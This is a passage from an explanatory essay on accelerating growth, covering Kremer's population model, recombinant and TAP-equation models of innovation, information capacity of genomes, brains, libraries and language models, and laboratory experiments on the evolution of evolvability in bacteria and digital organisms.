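Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, lets *L* depend on *A*. He assumes that everyone has the same chance of inventing something, so the growth rate of technology is *gp*, where *p* is the population and *g* is a constant. He also assumes, with Malthus, that population rises until income falls back to subsistence. If land accounts for a third of output, population is then proportional to the cube of technology and grows three times as fast, at a rate of 3*gp*. Hence

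d*p*/d*t* = 3*gp*².

This is hyperbolic growth, and it doesn't require a high feedback exponent φ. Kremer also tries φ = 0, where existing technology doesn't help inventors. The growth rate of population is then proportional to *p*^(2/3) instead of *p*, and population still becomes infinite at a finite date. If land's share of output is one third, this happens for any φ above −2, because better technology feeds more people and more people invent more.

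World population grew roughly hyperbolically for most of history. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of population figures, and the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026 (Li, Gao and colleagues, *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, 2026). Sandberg notes that population has not fitted such a curve since 1970. Kremer explains that people eventually have fewer children as they grow richer, which breaks the feedback loop.

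Kremer's best evidence comes from regions that lost contact with each other. At the end of the ice age, around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. If more people produce more technology, the largest region should have advanced furthest by 1500. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas with their cities and calendars, then Australia, then Tasmania, where people lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower. Kremer puts the probability of this order arising by chance at 1 in 24.

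He also calculated how densely people should have lived in each region, choosing *g* so that the Old World came out right.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Kremer's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (by choice of *g*) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

The prediction for the Americas is too low by a factor of more than six, and four regions are a small sample. A larger landmass also has more kinds of wild plants and animals to domesticate, so land could have helped in ways unrelated to the number of inventors. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with theories in which population does not affect technology.

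Kremer's model offers an alternative to the claim that new carriers sped up discovery. It holds *g* constant, so a person with a printing press is no more likely to invent something than a person with a stone axe, yet growth still accelerates. If carriers had made people much more inventive, the relation between population and its growth rate should have shifted at some point. Kremer tested for a shift in 1800 and found none in the full data, though one appeared when he left out the years after 1960. His comparison of regions can't separate the two explanations, because the populous regions also had writing.

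Machines that do research could restore the feedback loop that falling birth rates broke. If AI systems supply the labour, *L* rises in proportion to *A*, and the exponent on *A* becomes φ + λ. Ord traces this step back to Solomonoff's 1985 model and to Moravec. Li and colleagues illustrate it with another group's estimates, which amount to φ = −0.01 and λ = 1.40. The combined exponent is 1.39, and if capability starts out doubling every 4.5 months, the equation reaches infinity in under 17 months. They don't offer this as a forecast. The result depends heavily on λ, which in the standard theory is at most 1. At λ = 1 the exponent would be 0.99, and growth would not reach infinity in finite time.

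### New ideas as combinations of old ones

These equations don't explain why knowledge helps to produce more knowledge. In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) proposes that people form new ideas by combining old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties to get new ones. Ten ideas can form 45 pairs, and a hundred can form 4,950. If a fixed share of pairs produced something useful each year, the number of ideas would grow at a rate roughly proportional to its square and soon become infinite. Weitzman concludes that growth is limited by people's capacity to turn possible ideas into usable ones, which runs short long before the possible ideas do.

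Jones (2021), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, gives another reason why combination need not lead to explosive growth. People benefit mainly from the best combinations, and the best improves slowly as the number of combinations grows. Suppose the quality of these combinations, or recipes, follows an exponential distribution, in which very good ones are rare. Ten ingredients give about a thousand recipes, and the best is on average 7.5 times as good as a typical one. Twenty ingredients give about a million recipes, but the best is only about 14 times as good as a typical one. The quality of the best recipe rises roughly in line with the number of ingredients, even though each added ingredient doubles the number of recipes.

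Better tools for combining ideas may not make knowledge grow faster. In simulations for *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), AI makes ideas easier to combine, but researchers also combine ideas that lie closer together. Past a certain level of automation, knowledge grows more slowly.

### The adjacent possible

The biologist Stuart Kauffman calls everything that is one step away from what already exists the "adjacent possible". The equation based on this idea, known as the TAP equation, counts combinations of any size. If *M* is the number of objects at one step, the number at the next step is

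*M*(1 − μ) + α(2^*M* − *M* − 1).

The fraction μ of objects disappears at each step. The expression in brackets counts every possible combination of two or more objects, and α is the share of them that succeed. (Other versions make larger combinations less likely to succeed.)

*The TAP equation* (Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues, 2022) shows that if every combination of objects succeeds and no object disappears, two objects become 3, then 7, then 127, then about 10^38. With a low success rate, the same explosion follows a long plateau. Starting from two objects, the explosion comes after 85 steps if 1% of combinations succeed and after 7,800 steps if 0.01% do. The plateau ends because each new object at least doubles the number of possible combinations, so the next object takes at most half as long to appear.

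In the TAP equation, the same rule governs the plateau and the explosion, and a slow accumulation of objects is enough to cause the take-off. So rapid change after a long quiet period, such as the first 2.7 million years of toolmaking, does not prove that a new carrier such as speech or writing triggered it.

Losses do little to prevent explosive growth. With two objects and a 1% success rate, the objects die out if more than 0.5% of them disappear at each step. At 0.4999%, their number still explodes after 686 steps. Cortês and colleagues also study a version in which single objects can give rise to new ones without combining. In this version, the plateau becomes a smooth exponential, which gives almost no warning of the explosion.

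The equation has obvious weaknesses. It counts the same combinations again at every step, although correcting for this still leaves explosive growth (2, 3, 6, 59 and then about 6 × 10^17). It is also too general. *Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems That Do Work To Construct Their Expanding Phase Space?* (2022) applies it to molecules, living species and human tools, even though molecules have no carrier comparable to DNA or writing. And not everything that people make by combination grows faster than exponentially. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, found that the number of US patents has grown only exponentially since about 1860. They explain this by treating patents as combinations of technology codes, whose number grew only linearly until 1980.

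### How delays prevent infinity

If time is continuous, the TAP equation becomes, for large *M*, d*M*/d*t* proportional to 2^*M*, and *M* reaches infinity at a finite date. In discrete time, *M* stays finite because each step adds a finite number of objects. Bellina and colleagues conclude that the infinity comes from treating time as continuous and that real systems, which are discrete, don't reach it. They are right, but *M* still grows extremely fast in discrete time, where the value after 10^38 has more than 10^37 digits.

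Ord explains the difference by the generation time, his term for how long it takes to go once around the feedback loop. A quantity can reach infinity at a finite date only if this time shrinks towards zero. Li and colleagues model AI research in which it can't, because each improvement takes effect after a fixed delay. Feedback that would otherwise drive capability to infinity then produces a double exponential. For example, if each round squares capability, it goes from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million. This is a better argument for Kurzweil's curve than his own, because the delay produces the second exponential without assuming that spending grows on schedule.

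### No equation for the arrival of a carrier

In these models, a new carrier could appear only as a change in one of the constants. Writing might raise *c*, by making each researcher more productive, and printing might raise λ, by helping researchers avoid repeating each other's work. Either change would make discovery faster, but the modeller would have to choose its timing and size, because growth in *A* doesn't make a new carrier any more likely.

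A model of city growth in Sandberg's survey comes closer to a sequence with shrinking waits. Larger cities produce more per person, so growth accelerates toward infinity until resources run short. The city then collapses unless an innovation lifts the limit. Each cycle is shorter than the last. If output rises as the 1.2th power of population, a city that starts a cycle ten times larger has about 37% less time before the next crisis. The model shows that innovations would have to come faster to prevent collapse, but it doesn't explain why they would.

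In Li and colleagues' model, improvements arrive more often as capability rises. If each improvement were a new carrier, this would mean that every carrier shortens the wait for the next. But Li and colleagues assume the link between capability and the arrival rate, and each improvement only multiplies the same quantity, *A*. Applying their equation to the history of life would require a single measure that covers both genomes and libraries, and a reason why more information in genomes should have made the first neurons appear sooner.

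## How much information genomes, brains, libraries and digital media hold

The bit is the obvious measure of information for both genomes and libraries. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so two bits can distinguish four possibilities, and eight can distinguish 256. But the same object can hold very different numbers of bits, depending on what we count.

### Capacity, content and use

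A medium's raw capacity is the number of bits needed to specify any state it could be in. A book of 500,000 characters takes up 4 million bits if a computer uses eight bits per character. Compressed content is the length of the shortest description that would reproduce the text. English is so predictable that each character adds only about 1 bit for a reader who knows the language, so the book's compressed content is about 500,000 bits.

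Neither figure measures whether the information is useful, since a page of random letters is harder to compress than a page of Darwin. In 2003 the biologist Jack Szostak proposed a measure called functional information. If a fraction *F* of all possible sequences does a job at least as well as a given sequence, that sequence has −log₂ *F* bits of functional information. For *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library* (2001), Keefe and Szostak made trillions of proteins with 80 random amino acids in a row and estimated that about 1 in 10¹¹ could bind ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. With 20 possible amino acids at each position, the random stretch has a raw capacity of 346 bits, but binding ATP requires only about 37 bits of functional information.

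Functional information comes closest to what Kurzweil means by order. But nobody can test every possible genome or brain to find *F*, so researchers need proxies, such as the share of a genome that selection preserves or how much a person remembers.

### Genomes

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. At 2 bits each, that makes 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. Sagan's figure was about three times as high. Most human cells carry two copies of the genome, one from each parent, but the copies are so alike that a few megabytes could record the differences.

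Selection preserves only a small part of this. It removes harmful mutations, so stretches of DNA that matter change more slowly than the rest. In *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, Rands and colleagues (2014) compared the human genome with those of other mammals to find these stretches. The 8.2% comes to about 64 megabytes. In *Evolutionary constraint and innovation across hundreds of placental mammals*, Christmas, Kaplow and colleagues (2023) put the share at at least 10.7%, or about 83 megabytes. Even these bases don't all carry 2 bits of functional information, because many can change without harm.

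The size of a genome does not show how complex the organism is. *The Origin of Intelligence* lists genomes that grow with complexity, from a virus with one page of information through a bacterium with a thousand pages and an amoeba with 500 books to a human with a small library, but this pattern depends on which organisms are included. An onion has about five times as much DNA as a human, a small fern from New Caledonia has about fifty times as much, and some pufferfish have an eighth as much. Most of the extra DNA in large genomes consists of repeated sequences, many of them genetic parasites that insert new copies of themselves. These sequences add raw capacity, but they compress well and mostly do nothing for the organism.

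*An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere* (Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell, 2015) gives average genome sizes of 5,958 million base pairs for plants and 4,456 million for animals. The average for prokaryotes, which are bacteria and other cells without a nucleus, is 3.2 million. So genomes grew more than a thousandfold between simple cells and large organisms, but plants, which have no nervous system, have more DNA on average than animals.

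Landenmark and colleagues estimated all the DNA on Earth by multiplying the number of cells in each group of organisms by the group's average genome size. They estimated that 5 × 10³⁰ prokaryotic cells hold 1.6 × 10³⁷ base pairs. For plants and animals, they calculated the number of cells by dividing total biomass by the mass of a cell. The total was (5.3 ± 3.6) × 10³⁷ base pairs, or about 1.3 × 10³⁷ bytes. Separate calculations from the DNA in soil and water and from the carbon in living things gave totals of the same order of magnitude.

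This total counts every base pair in every cell separately, so it includes a single oak tree's genome trillions of times. Landenmark and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that even clones interact differently with their surroundings. That is a fair reason to count copies when measuring biological activity, but a second copy of a genome adds almost no new information. If 10 million species each had one genome of human size, storing them all would take about 8 petabytes (a petabyte is 10¹⁵ bytes), roughly 10²¹ times less than the total. This estimate ignores variation within species, and there may be far more than 10 million species of microbe, but no plausible correction would raise it by a factor of 10²¹.

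Their estimate of the biosphere's processing speed is less believable. They assume that cells transcribe all this DNA at 30 bases per second, and conclude that the biosphere could have 10²² times the power of the fastest supercomputer of the time. This calculation requires a separate enzyme working on every base pair at once, but a single enzyme covers dozens of base pairs.

### What people remember and what synapses could hold

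In 1986, the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated the capacity of human memory from what people remembered in tests. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) explains his method. Landauer collected experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, then took a test minutes or days later. Many of the tests were multiple-choice, so that even a vague memory would count. He compared the scores with those of people who had never seen the material, converted the difference into bits and divided by the time spent studying.

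People remembered close to 2 bits per second for every kind of material. Over a lifetime this adds up to somewhat more than a billion bits, or 125 to a few hundred megabytes. Merkle thinks the estimate is probably accurate only to within a factor of ten, and it leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle.

Estimates based on anatomy are far higher. They use synapse size, because larger synapses pass on stronger signals. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) studied the rat hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories. They looked for places where one nerve fibre made two synapses on the same branch of another cell. Both synapses had received the same signals, so any difference in their size shows how imprecisely the brain sets that size. In 17 such pairs, sizes typically varied by only about 8%. Synapses in the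 tissue ranged over a factor of 60 in size, which left room for 26 sizes that an observer could tell apart 69% of the time. Since 2^4.7 is about 26, each synapse could store 4.7 bits.

*Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (Samavat, Bartol and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the same tissue by sorting the synapses into bins that don't overlap, and found 24 sizes. A synapse would hold 4.59 bits if all 24 were equally common, but they aren't, which reduces the figure to 4.1. The new method is also less sensitive to outliers. Adding one unusually large synapse raises its count from 24 to 25, but raises the old method's count from 26 to 39. The correction makes little difference to the total for the brain, because even 39 sizes would give only 5.3 bits per synapse.

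A human brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses. If they resemble those in the rat hippocampus, they have a raw capacity of about 51 terabytes (a terabyte is 10¹² bytes), which is roughly 400,000 times Landauer's billion bits. The anatomical figure is the amount of information someone could read off by inspecting every synapse, whereas Landauer measured what people could retrieve from memory. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* draws the same distinction and points out that a network has to retrieve its memories through the firing of its cells. A brain may also spread one memory over many synapses, and it uses many synapses for jobs that memory tests don't cover.

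Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, try to narrow the gap by estimating how much information could enter the brain. The genome can supply at most 0.8 gigabytes. A person who took in 10 bits per second without sleeping for 100 years would add less than 4 gigabytes. The total is about 5 gigabytes, a ten-thousandth of what the synapses could hold.

The weak point in this argument is its assumption that information reaches the synapses only through the 10-bit channel. Zheng and Meister discuss kittens raised among vertical stripes, which rewired part of their visual cortex. The orientations represented there, which normally span 180 degrees, spanned about 40. Learning this takes only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. But this is a very simple regularity, and an animal may absorb more when it learns to run or recognise faces. Zheng and Meister accept that unconscious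 learning might carry more information, though they know of no convincing account of how.

### The narrow channel between people

The figure of 10 bits per second comes from tasks with a clear right answer. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second, at about 1 bit per character. A champion who studies a scrambled Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded takes in 65 bits in 5.5 seconds, or 12 bits per second. People have memorised a shuffled pack of cards at 18 bits per second. By contrast, the light-sensitive cone cells of one eye can deliver about 1.6 billion bits per second.

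*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that these rates count which key a person presses, because that changes the text, but not how hard they press it. The rates therefore measure useful output and don't indicate how much processing the brain does.

Speech is not much faster. Zheng and Meister list about 13 bits per second for listening to English at a comfortable pace and 39 for speech across 17 languages. The calculation behind the higher figure removes less of the predictability of language, so these rates depend heavily on the method. Reading reaches 28 to 45 bits per second. Writing, print and screens let people keep and share far more information than speech did, but they barely changed how fast a person can take it in.

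### Libraries and digital storage

At 4 million bits per book, a library of 20 million books has a raw capacity of 10 terabytes, a fifth of the synaptic capacity of one brain. But even compressed to about 1.25 terabytes, its text is some 10,000 times what Landauer thought a person remembers.

Hilbert and López (2011), in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, added up the capacity of some 60 technologies, from paper and vinyl records to hard disks. They counted the bytes that would remain after the best available compression, to make a film on videotape comparable with the same film on disc. Total storage capacity rose from 2.6 exabytes in 1986 to 295 in 2007 (an exabyte is 10¹⁸ bytes), doubling about every three years. By 2007, 94% of it was digital. Paper storage grew from 8.7 to 19.4 petabytes, but its share of the total fell from 0.33% to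 0.007%. Much of the new capacity went to pictures, sound and video, which take up far more space than text, so knowledge did not necessarily grow as much as the number of bytes.

Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp (2016), in *Information in the Biosphere*, put digital storage in 2014 at 5 zettabytes, about 900 times the raw capacity of one genome from every living person. This was smaller than the information in all the world's DNA by a factor of more than 10¹⁵, although they wrote that digital information had reached a similar magnitude to the information in the biosphere. They calculated that growth of 30 to 40% a year would close this gap in about 110 years. That isn't a realistic forecast, because digital media as dense as DNA would have to weigh as much as all the world's DNA, which Landenmark and colleagues put at 50 billion tonnes.

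More recent totals often mix up storage with traffic. The market research firm IDC estimated that people and machines created or copied 64.2 zettabytes of data in 2020, but that less than 2% of it survived into 2021. IDC put the capacity of all installed storage devices at 6.7 zettabytes. The synapses of everyone alive then had a combined raw capacity about 60 times as large.

### Language models

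A language model stores what it has learned in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts fit. They invented people, gave each one a random birth date, university, employer and so on, and trained models on their biographies. Because the facts were random, the researchers knew exactly how many bits a model needed to answer correctly. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, and those trained on each fact 100 times stored about 1. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters would hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li believe is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks.

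When the training data had seven parts useless text to one part useful text, models trained on each useful fact 100 times stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the useless text. Putting a marker in front of the useful passages raised this to half.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings in place of biographies. They measured how many fewer bits it takes to describe the training data with the model than without it. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so the models could only memorise them, and they levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits. On ordinary text, models memorised until they were full. Given more data than they could hold, they memorised less about particular passages and began to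 learn general patterns.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises these results as 2 to 4 bits per parameter, but later measurements vary more. *Linger and Lose* (2026) found 2.5 to 3.3 bits with a method like that of Morris and colleagues, and changing only the method changed the figure for ordinary models by a factor of about 1.5 to 2. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found 0.78 bits for small models that had to memorise random labels.

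All of these figures are well below the 16 bits that a parameter usually occupies. The 4.1 bits of a synapse are the counterpart of those 16 bits, not of the 2 or 3.6 bits per parameter that can be retrieved from a model. At 2 bits per parameter, even a model with a trillion parameters would hold 250 gigabytes, a fifth of the compressed text in the library of 20 million books. So a language model can store less information than its training texts contain, and any advantage it has over them must come from how it uses that information.

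### Copying speed and copying error

A human cell copies its 6.2 billion base pairs in about eight hours, or 430,000 bits per second, by working at thousands of places at once. Each child has about 70 new mutations, or roughly one error per 80 million bases. Copying by hand is much slower and less accurate. Zheng and Meister cite a brain implant that decoded a patient's imagined handwriting at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second, and a scribe was probably not much faster. When volunteers typed copies of sentences for Dhakal, Feit and colleagues' *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (2018), about 1% of characters were still wrong in the finished text, though a careful scribe would do better.

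A hand press made about 250 impressions an hour, or about 140 bits per second at 2,000 characters each. The press repeats the typesetter's mistakes in every copy but adds few of its own. Digital copying is faster and more accurate than any of these methods. A typical American home downloads 262 million bits per second, according to The New York Times (2024), and hard disk makers commonly promise no more than one unreadable bit in 10¹⁴.

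| Carrier | Capacity | Copying speed (bits per second) | Copying error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA (human) | 775 MB raw; 64 to 83 MB under selection | 430,000 per cell | 1 in 80 million bases per generation |
| Brain | 51 TB raw; 125 MB or more remembered | about 2 learned | no direct copying |
| Speech | no lasting store | 13 to 39 | no standard figure |
| Handwriting | 0.5 MB per book; 10 TB per large library | about 1.5 | up to about 1% of characters |
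| Print | same as handwriting | about 140 per hand press | few new errors per copy |
| Digital media | 6.7 ZB worldwide in 2020 | 262 million per home connection | about 1 in 10¹⁴ bits |

A fast typist would need at least ten years to copy a human genome of 3.1 billion letters, and at a 1% error rate would make 31 million mistakes. A home internet connection would need 24 seconds, and about one copy in 16,000 would contain an unreadable bit. Copying became far slower and less accurate when information moved from genes to brains, and only digital media now copy both faster and more accurately than DNA. But a parent passes on a genome only once per child. Spread over a generation of 25 years, this comes to about 8 bits per second, which is slower than speech.

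The storage claim therefore holds only on some measures, and none of them rises at every step. A brain has more raw capacity than a large library. Worldwide totals fall from the oldest carrier to the newest, from DNA to brains to digital media. The claim fits best if we count the DNA that selection preserves, what a person remembers and the compressed text of a library. Even then, the tenfold uncertainty in Landauer's estimate could erase the brain's lead over the genome, which looks secure only when we count synapses. The clearest gains came with writing, which let people store more than anyone could remember, and with digital media, which store far more than paper.

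## How biological evolution can improve its own ability to evolve

A genome can speed up adaptation without storing more information, by producing useful mutations more often. Biologists define evolvability as the capacity of a population or lineage to produce heritable variation that can be adaptive. If evolvability improves as life evolves, Kurzweil's feedback loop, in which each stage supplies better methods for the next, operated in DNA before any later information carrier existed.

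### Rival meanings of the word

The biologist Richard Dawkins popularised the term in his 1989 essay "The Evolution of Evolvability". He had written a computer program that drew branching figures from a few numerical "genes". When he added genes for symmetry and repeated segments, he could breed a much wider range of figures. He suggested that a few changes in how embryos develop had similarly widened the range of forms that real animals could evolve. The word is older than his essay, though he sometimes gets credit for coining it. Crother and Murray (2019), in *Early usage and meaning of evolvability*, traced it to a 1931 essay by the Scottish naturalist J. Arthur Thomson, who meant little more by it than the ability to evolve.

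Later definitions differ over what has this ability and on what timescale.

- For David Houle (1992), evolvability is the heritable variation that a population already has.
- Wagner and Altenberg (1996), in *Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability*, define it as "the genome's ability to produce adaptive variants".
- Marc Kirschner and John Gerhart (1998) define it as an organism's capacity to generate heritable variation in its traits. In their view, evolvable organisms suffer fewer lethal mutations and need fewer mutations to produce something new.
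- Massimo Pigliucci (2008) treats evolvability as a family of overlapping ideas, which range from variation within a population to rare events such as the major transitions.

Wagner and Altenberg separate variation, the differences that exist now, from variability, the tendency to produce differences. Variability is like solubility, which a lump of sugar has even when dry. Variation is much easier to measure. Pélabon, Agudelo-Cantero and colleagues (2025), in *Evolvability*, give figures for variation in more than 2,600 traits. If selection on a trait were as strong as selection on fitness itself, the median trait would change by 0.37% per generation and double in 187 generations. Measures of length would take 715 generations to double, and measures of fertility would take 30. But selection can use up existing variation unless mutation replaces it, so a lasting increase in the speed of evolution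 depends on variability.

### How genes map to traits

The effect of a mutation depends on how genes influence traits, a relationship biologists call the genotype–phenotype map. Wagner and Altenberg illustrate its importance with two computer experiments. In 1959, Friedberg tried to evolve programs by randomly altering their code and keeping the best, but the alterations scrambled what the programs did. Koza succeeded in 1992 by swapping whole branches between programs. Both used variation and selection, but only Koza's programs were structured so that a random change had a reasonable chance of helping.

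Modularity is one such structure. In a modular map, each gene mostly affects traits that work together. When researchers switched on a fruit fly gene called *eyeless* in the wrong tissues, extra eyes grew on the flies' wings, legs and antennae, with cells that responded to light. A change in one gene can therefore produce a whole eye in a new place, with its parts still properly arranged.

Modularity also makes a mutation that improves one trait less likely to spoil others. Suppose a mutation has an independent 20% chance of damaging each additional trait it affects. It does no damage 80% of the time if it affects one additional trait, but only about 1% of the time if it affects twenty. More modularity isn't always better, though. Pélabon and colleagues point out that when genes affect many traits, each trait also has more genes that can produce variation in it.

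When a gene is duplicated, one copy can keep doing the old job while mutations alter the other. Most spare copies decay, but a few acquire new functions. The biologist Andreas Wagner (2022) reports in *Adaptive evolvability through direct selection instead of indirect, second-order selection* that about 65% of plant genes are duplicates.

Robustness, the tendency of a trait to stay the same when genes mutate, can help a population adapt faster, even though it means fewer mutations change the trait. Harmless mutations accumulate, so individuals with the same trait come to have different genomes, and a single further mutation can produce different new traits in each. Draghi, Parsons and colleagues (2010) showed in a mathematical model that this diversity can speed up adaptation as long as each individual can reach only some of the possible traits by mutation. If every individual could reach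 all of them, having different genomes would not help.

Wagner describes a family of proteins that respond to steroid hormones. More than 450 million years ago, the ancestral protein bound to one kind of DNA sequence, and a later branch of the family switched to another. Eleven mutations outside the part that recognises DNA made the protein bind DNA more strongly. They didn't change its target, but they caused a more than 20-fold rise in the share of mutants able to bind the new one.

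Raising the mutation rate is another way to get more useful variants, but a crude one. According to *Quantitative analysis of relationship between mutation rate and speed of adaptation*, higher rates can speed up adaptation under some conditions, but very high rates can lower fitness because harmful mutations usually outnumber beneficial ones.

### Why selection should neglect future benefits

Natural selection acts on present differences in survival and reproduction. A mutation that only makes later mutations more useful has no immediate benefit, so selection doesn't preserve it until those later mutations arrive. It may even be harmful. *Natural selection at multiple scales* (2024) explains that extra variability often makes organisms worse at what they already do well. Population growth puts delayed benefits at a further disadvantage, because offspring born now will make up a larger share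 of a growing population than the same number born later.

Selection can still favour such a mutation indirectly, through the later mutations it makes possible. Biologists call this second-order selection, and Wagner shows that it works only under restrictive conditions. A "mutator" is a mutation that raises the mutation rate by damaging DNA repair. It can spread alongside a beneficial mutation that it happens to cause, though sex can separate the two by shuffling genes. Once the population has adapted, most new mutations are harmful, and selection works against the mutator. Selection for robustness instead requires more than one new neutral mutation to enter the population per generation. Some viruses and microbes may meet this condition, but many organisms with complex cells don't.

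Selection among lineages offers a way around the problem without requiring foresight. When the environment keeps changing and some lineages adapt more readily than others, those that fail to adapt die out and the survivors' descendants replace them. Lineages then compete much as individuals do, but over longer periods. If the same challenges keep returning, the remaining lineages will be those whose evolutionary history enables them to adapt quickly to those challenges.

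### Bacteria that had to keep switching

In *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025) set up this process in the laboratory. They grew the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* in unshaken glass vessels, where it evolves back and forth between two forms. One form makes large amounts of cellulose and builds a mat at the surface, where there is oxygen. Once a mat exists, cells that don't make cellulose can live in it without using resources to make it, so mutants of this second form spread. When these cells grow on their own, they use up the oxygen in the liquid, which gives mat-builders the advantage again.

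The researchers required each lineage to switch form repeatedly. A mat-building lineage had six days to produce a mutant that made no cellulose, and a lineage without cellulose had three days to produce a mat-builder. They then started the next round from a single colony of the new form, so every switch needed a new mutation. If a lineage failed, they declared it extinct and replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor. They ran four metapopulations, A to D, of eight lineages each. Without replacement, all four would have died out early.

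In groups A and C, lineages with broken DNA repair took over, and their mutation rates rose about 300-fold and 350-fold across the genome. All the lineages in group D died out at the 48th switch. In group B, a lineage emerged that mutated quickly in one part of its genome, while the mutation rate elsewhere stayed the same.

Barnett and colleagues traced 548 mutations in 84 genes to reconstruct what happened in B. Many lineages switched by routes that were dead ends, for example by destroying the machinery that makes cellulose. Over time, one regulatory gene came to account for 306 of the 520 switches. Its protein breaks down a signalling molecule that turns on cellulose production, so cells start building mats when a mutation disables the gene and stop when another restores it.

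In 186 of those 306 switches, the bacteria gained or lost copies of a seven-letter DNA sequence near the start of the gene. The sequence resembles the letters next to it, so the two DNA strands can slip out of line during copying and leave one copy too many or too few. Cells read a gene three letters at a time, so seven extra letters garble everything after them and disable the gene. Losing the extra copy repairs the gene, and so does gaining two more, because 21 letters make seven complete triplets.

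The gene became more prone to these slips in stages. In the ancestry of the successful lineage, 24 earlier mutations had altered the gene or the DNA just before it, each switching the bacteria from one form to the other. Several of them made cells transcribe the gene up to 30 times as often as the ancestor did, and transcription makes mutation more likely. The rate of slips was already three times higher before the sequence had any extra copies. One extra copy raised it another 150-fold, and with five extra copies it was more than 10,000 times the original rate.

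As lineages began to switch through this sequence, the extinction rate fell from 26% to 10% per switch. If the switches were independent, the chance of surviving ten in a row would rise from about 5% to 35%. Cells that inherited the first extra copy were about five times as likely to survive the next switch as cells that had switched through any other mutation, with an uncertainty range of about two to thirteen times.

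A second experiment tested whether harsher conditions would favour even faster mutation. The researchers started 32 lineages from a cell with one extra copy, made the populations 30 times smaller and allowed only 24 hours per switch. Every lineage that made its first switch by losing the extra copy died at the next switch. The survivors had gained copies instead, and after ten switches they averaged eight extra copies and had as many as sixteen. This is the best evidence that selection among lineages drove the change, because the mutation rate rose when survival depended on it.

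The bacteria's unstable sequence made an old change easy to repeat, which helped because the experiment kept requiring that change. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Insights into Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) presents the result as a glimpse of how evolution can gain what looks like foresight, though it is closer to memory. Barnett and colleagues call their conditions contrived and think such strict selection is rare in nature, but they expect disease-causing bacteria to face something similar as they evade the immune system. The genomes of such bacteria contain many unstable repeats of this kind. The evidence for the local mechanism is still thin because the mechanism evolved in only one of the four groups.

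### The less fit bacteria that won

The Scientist's *Evolvability, observed* reports that Robert Woods and colleagues (2011) found selection for evolvability in *Escherichia coli* without making the bacteria switch between forms. They revived frozen bacteria from the 500th generation of a long-running evolution experiment. Some belonged to lines that later took over the population and others to lines that later died out. The eventual losers were fitter at that stage, but when the researchers restarted evolution many times from both kinds, the descendants of the eventual winners tended to overtake those of the eventual losers.

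The losers had a mutation in the gene *topA*, which affects how tightly DNA coils. The mutation helped them at first but left them unable to benefit from a later one that helped the winners. A line with better prospects can therefore beat a fitter rival if it survives until the better mutation arrives. The winners' advantage came from avoiding the losers' *topA* mutation, whereas the *Pseudomonas* lineage had built up a special mechanism for evolving.

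### Digital organisms in a switching world

Bacteria have too many possible mutations to test them all, but computer programs can be small enough to make this possible. In *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024) used Avida, a system in which programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for space and processing time. *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* argues that such studies are true experiments, not simulations, because the programs really vary, inherit traits and undergo selection.

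Each program had 100 instructions, and a population could hold up to 22,500 programs. One environment rewarded programs for certain logical tasks and penalised them for others, and a second environment reversed the rewards and penalties. *How Evolution Got So Good At Evolving* (Cowing, 2025) compares the tasks to red and blue berries, each nutritious in one environment and poisonous in the other. Some populations stayed in one environment for about 30,000 generations. Others switched environments every 3, 30 or 300 generations on average, or received a random mixture of rewards.

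Kumawat and colleagues then took the most common program from each population and tested every version of it with one or two changed instructions, more than three million per program. They counted how many were perfectly adapted to the opposite environment.

| Environment | Median number of mutants adapted to the opposite environment |
|---|---|
| Constant (the first environment) | 1 |
| Random rewards, changing every 30 generations | 16 |
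| Switching every 300 generations | 4,556 |
| Switching every 30 generations | 45,802.5 |

The last figure is about 1.5% of the mutants tested for each program. These programs had evolved to a border between the two ways of life, where a single mutation was often enough to switch from one to the other. Environments that changed randomly or switched very fast did not have this effect, so the changes had to be predictable and slow enough for the population to adapt.

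In further runs, Kumawat and colleagues let the mutation rate evolve too. It started at one error per 1,000 instructions copied, then fell to about one in 136,000 in the constant environment but stayed near one in 1,100 where the environment switched every 30 generations.

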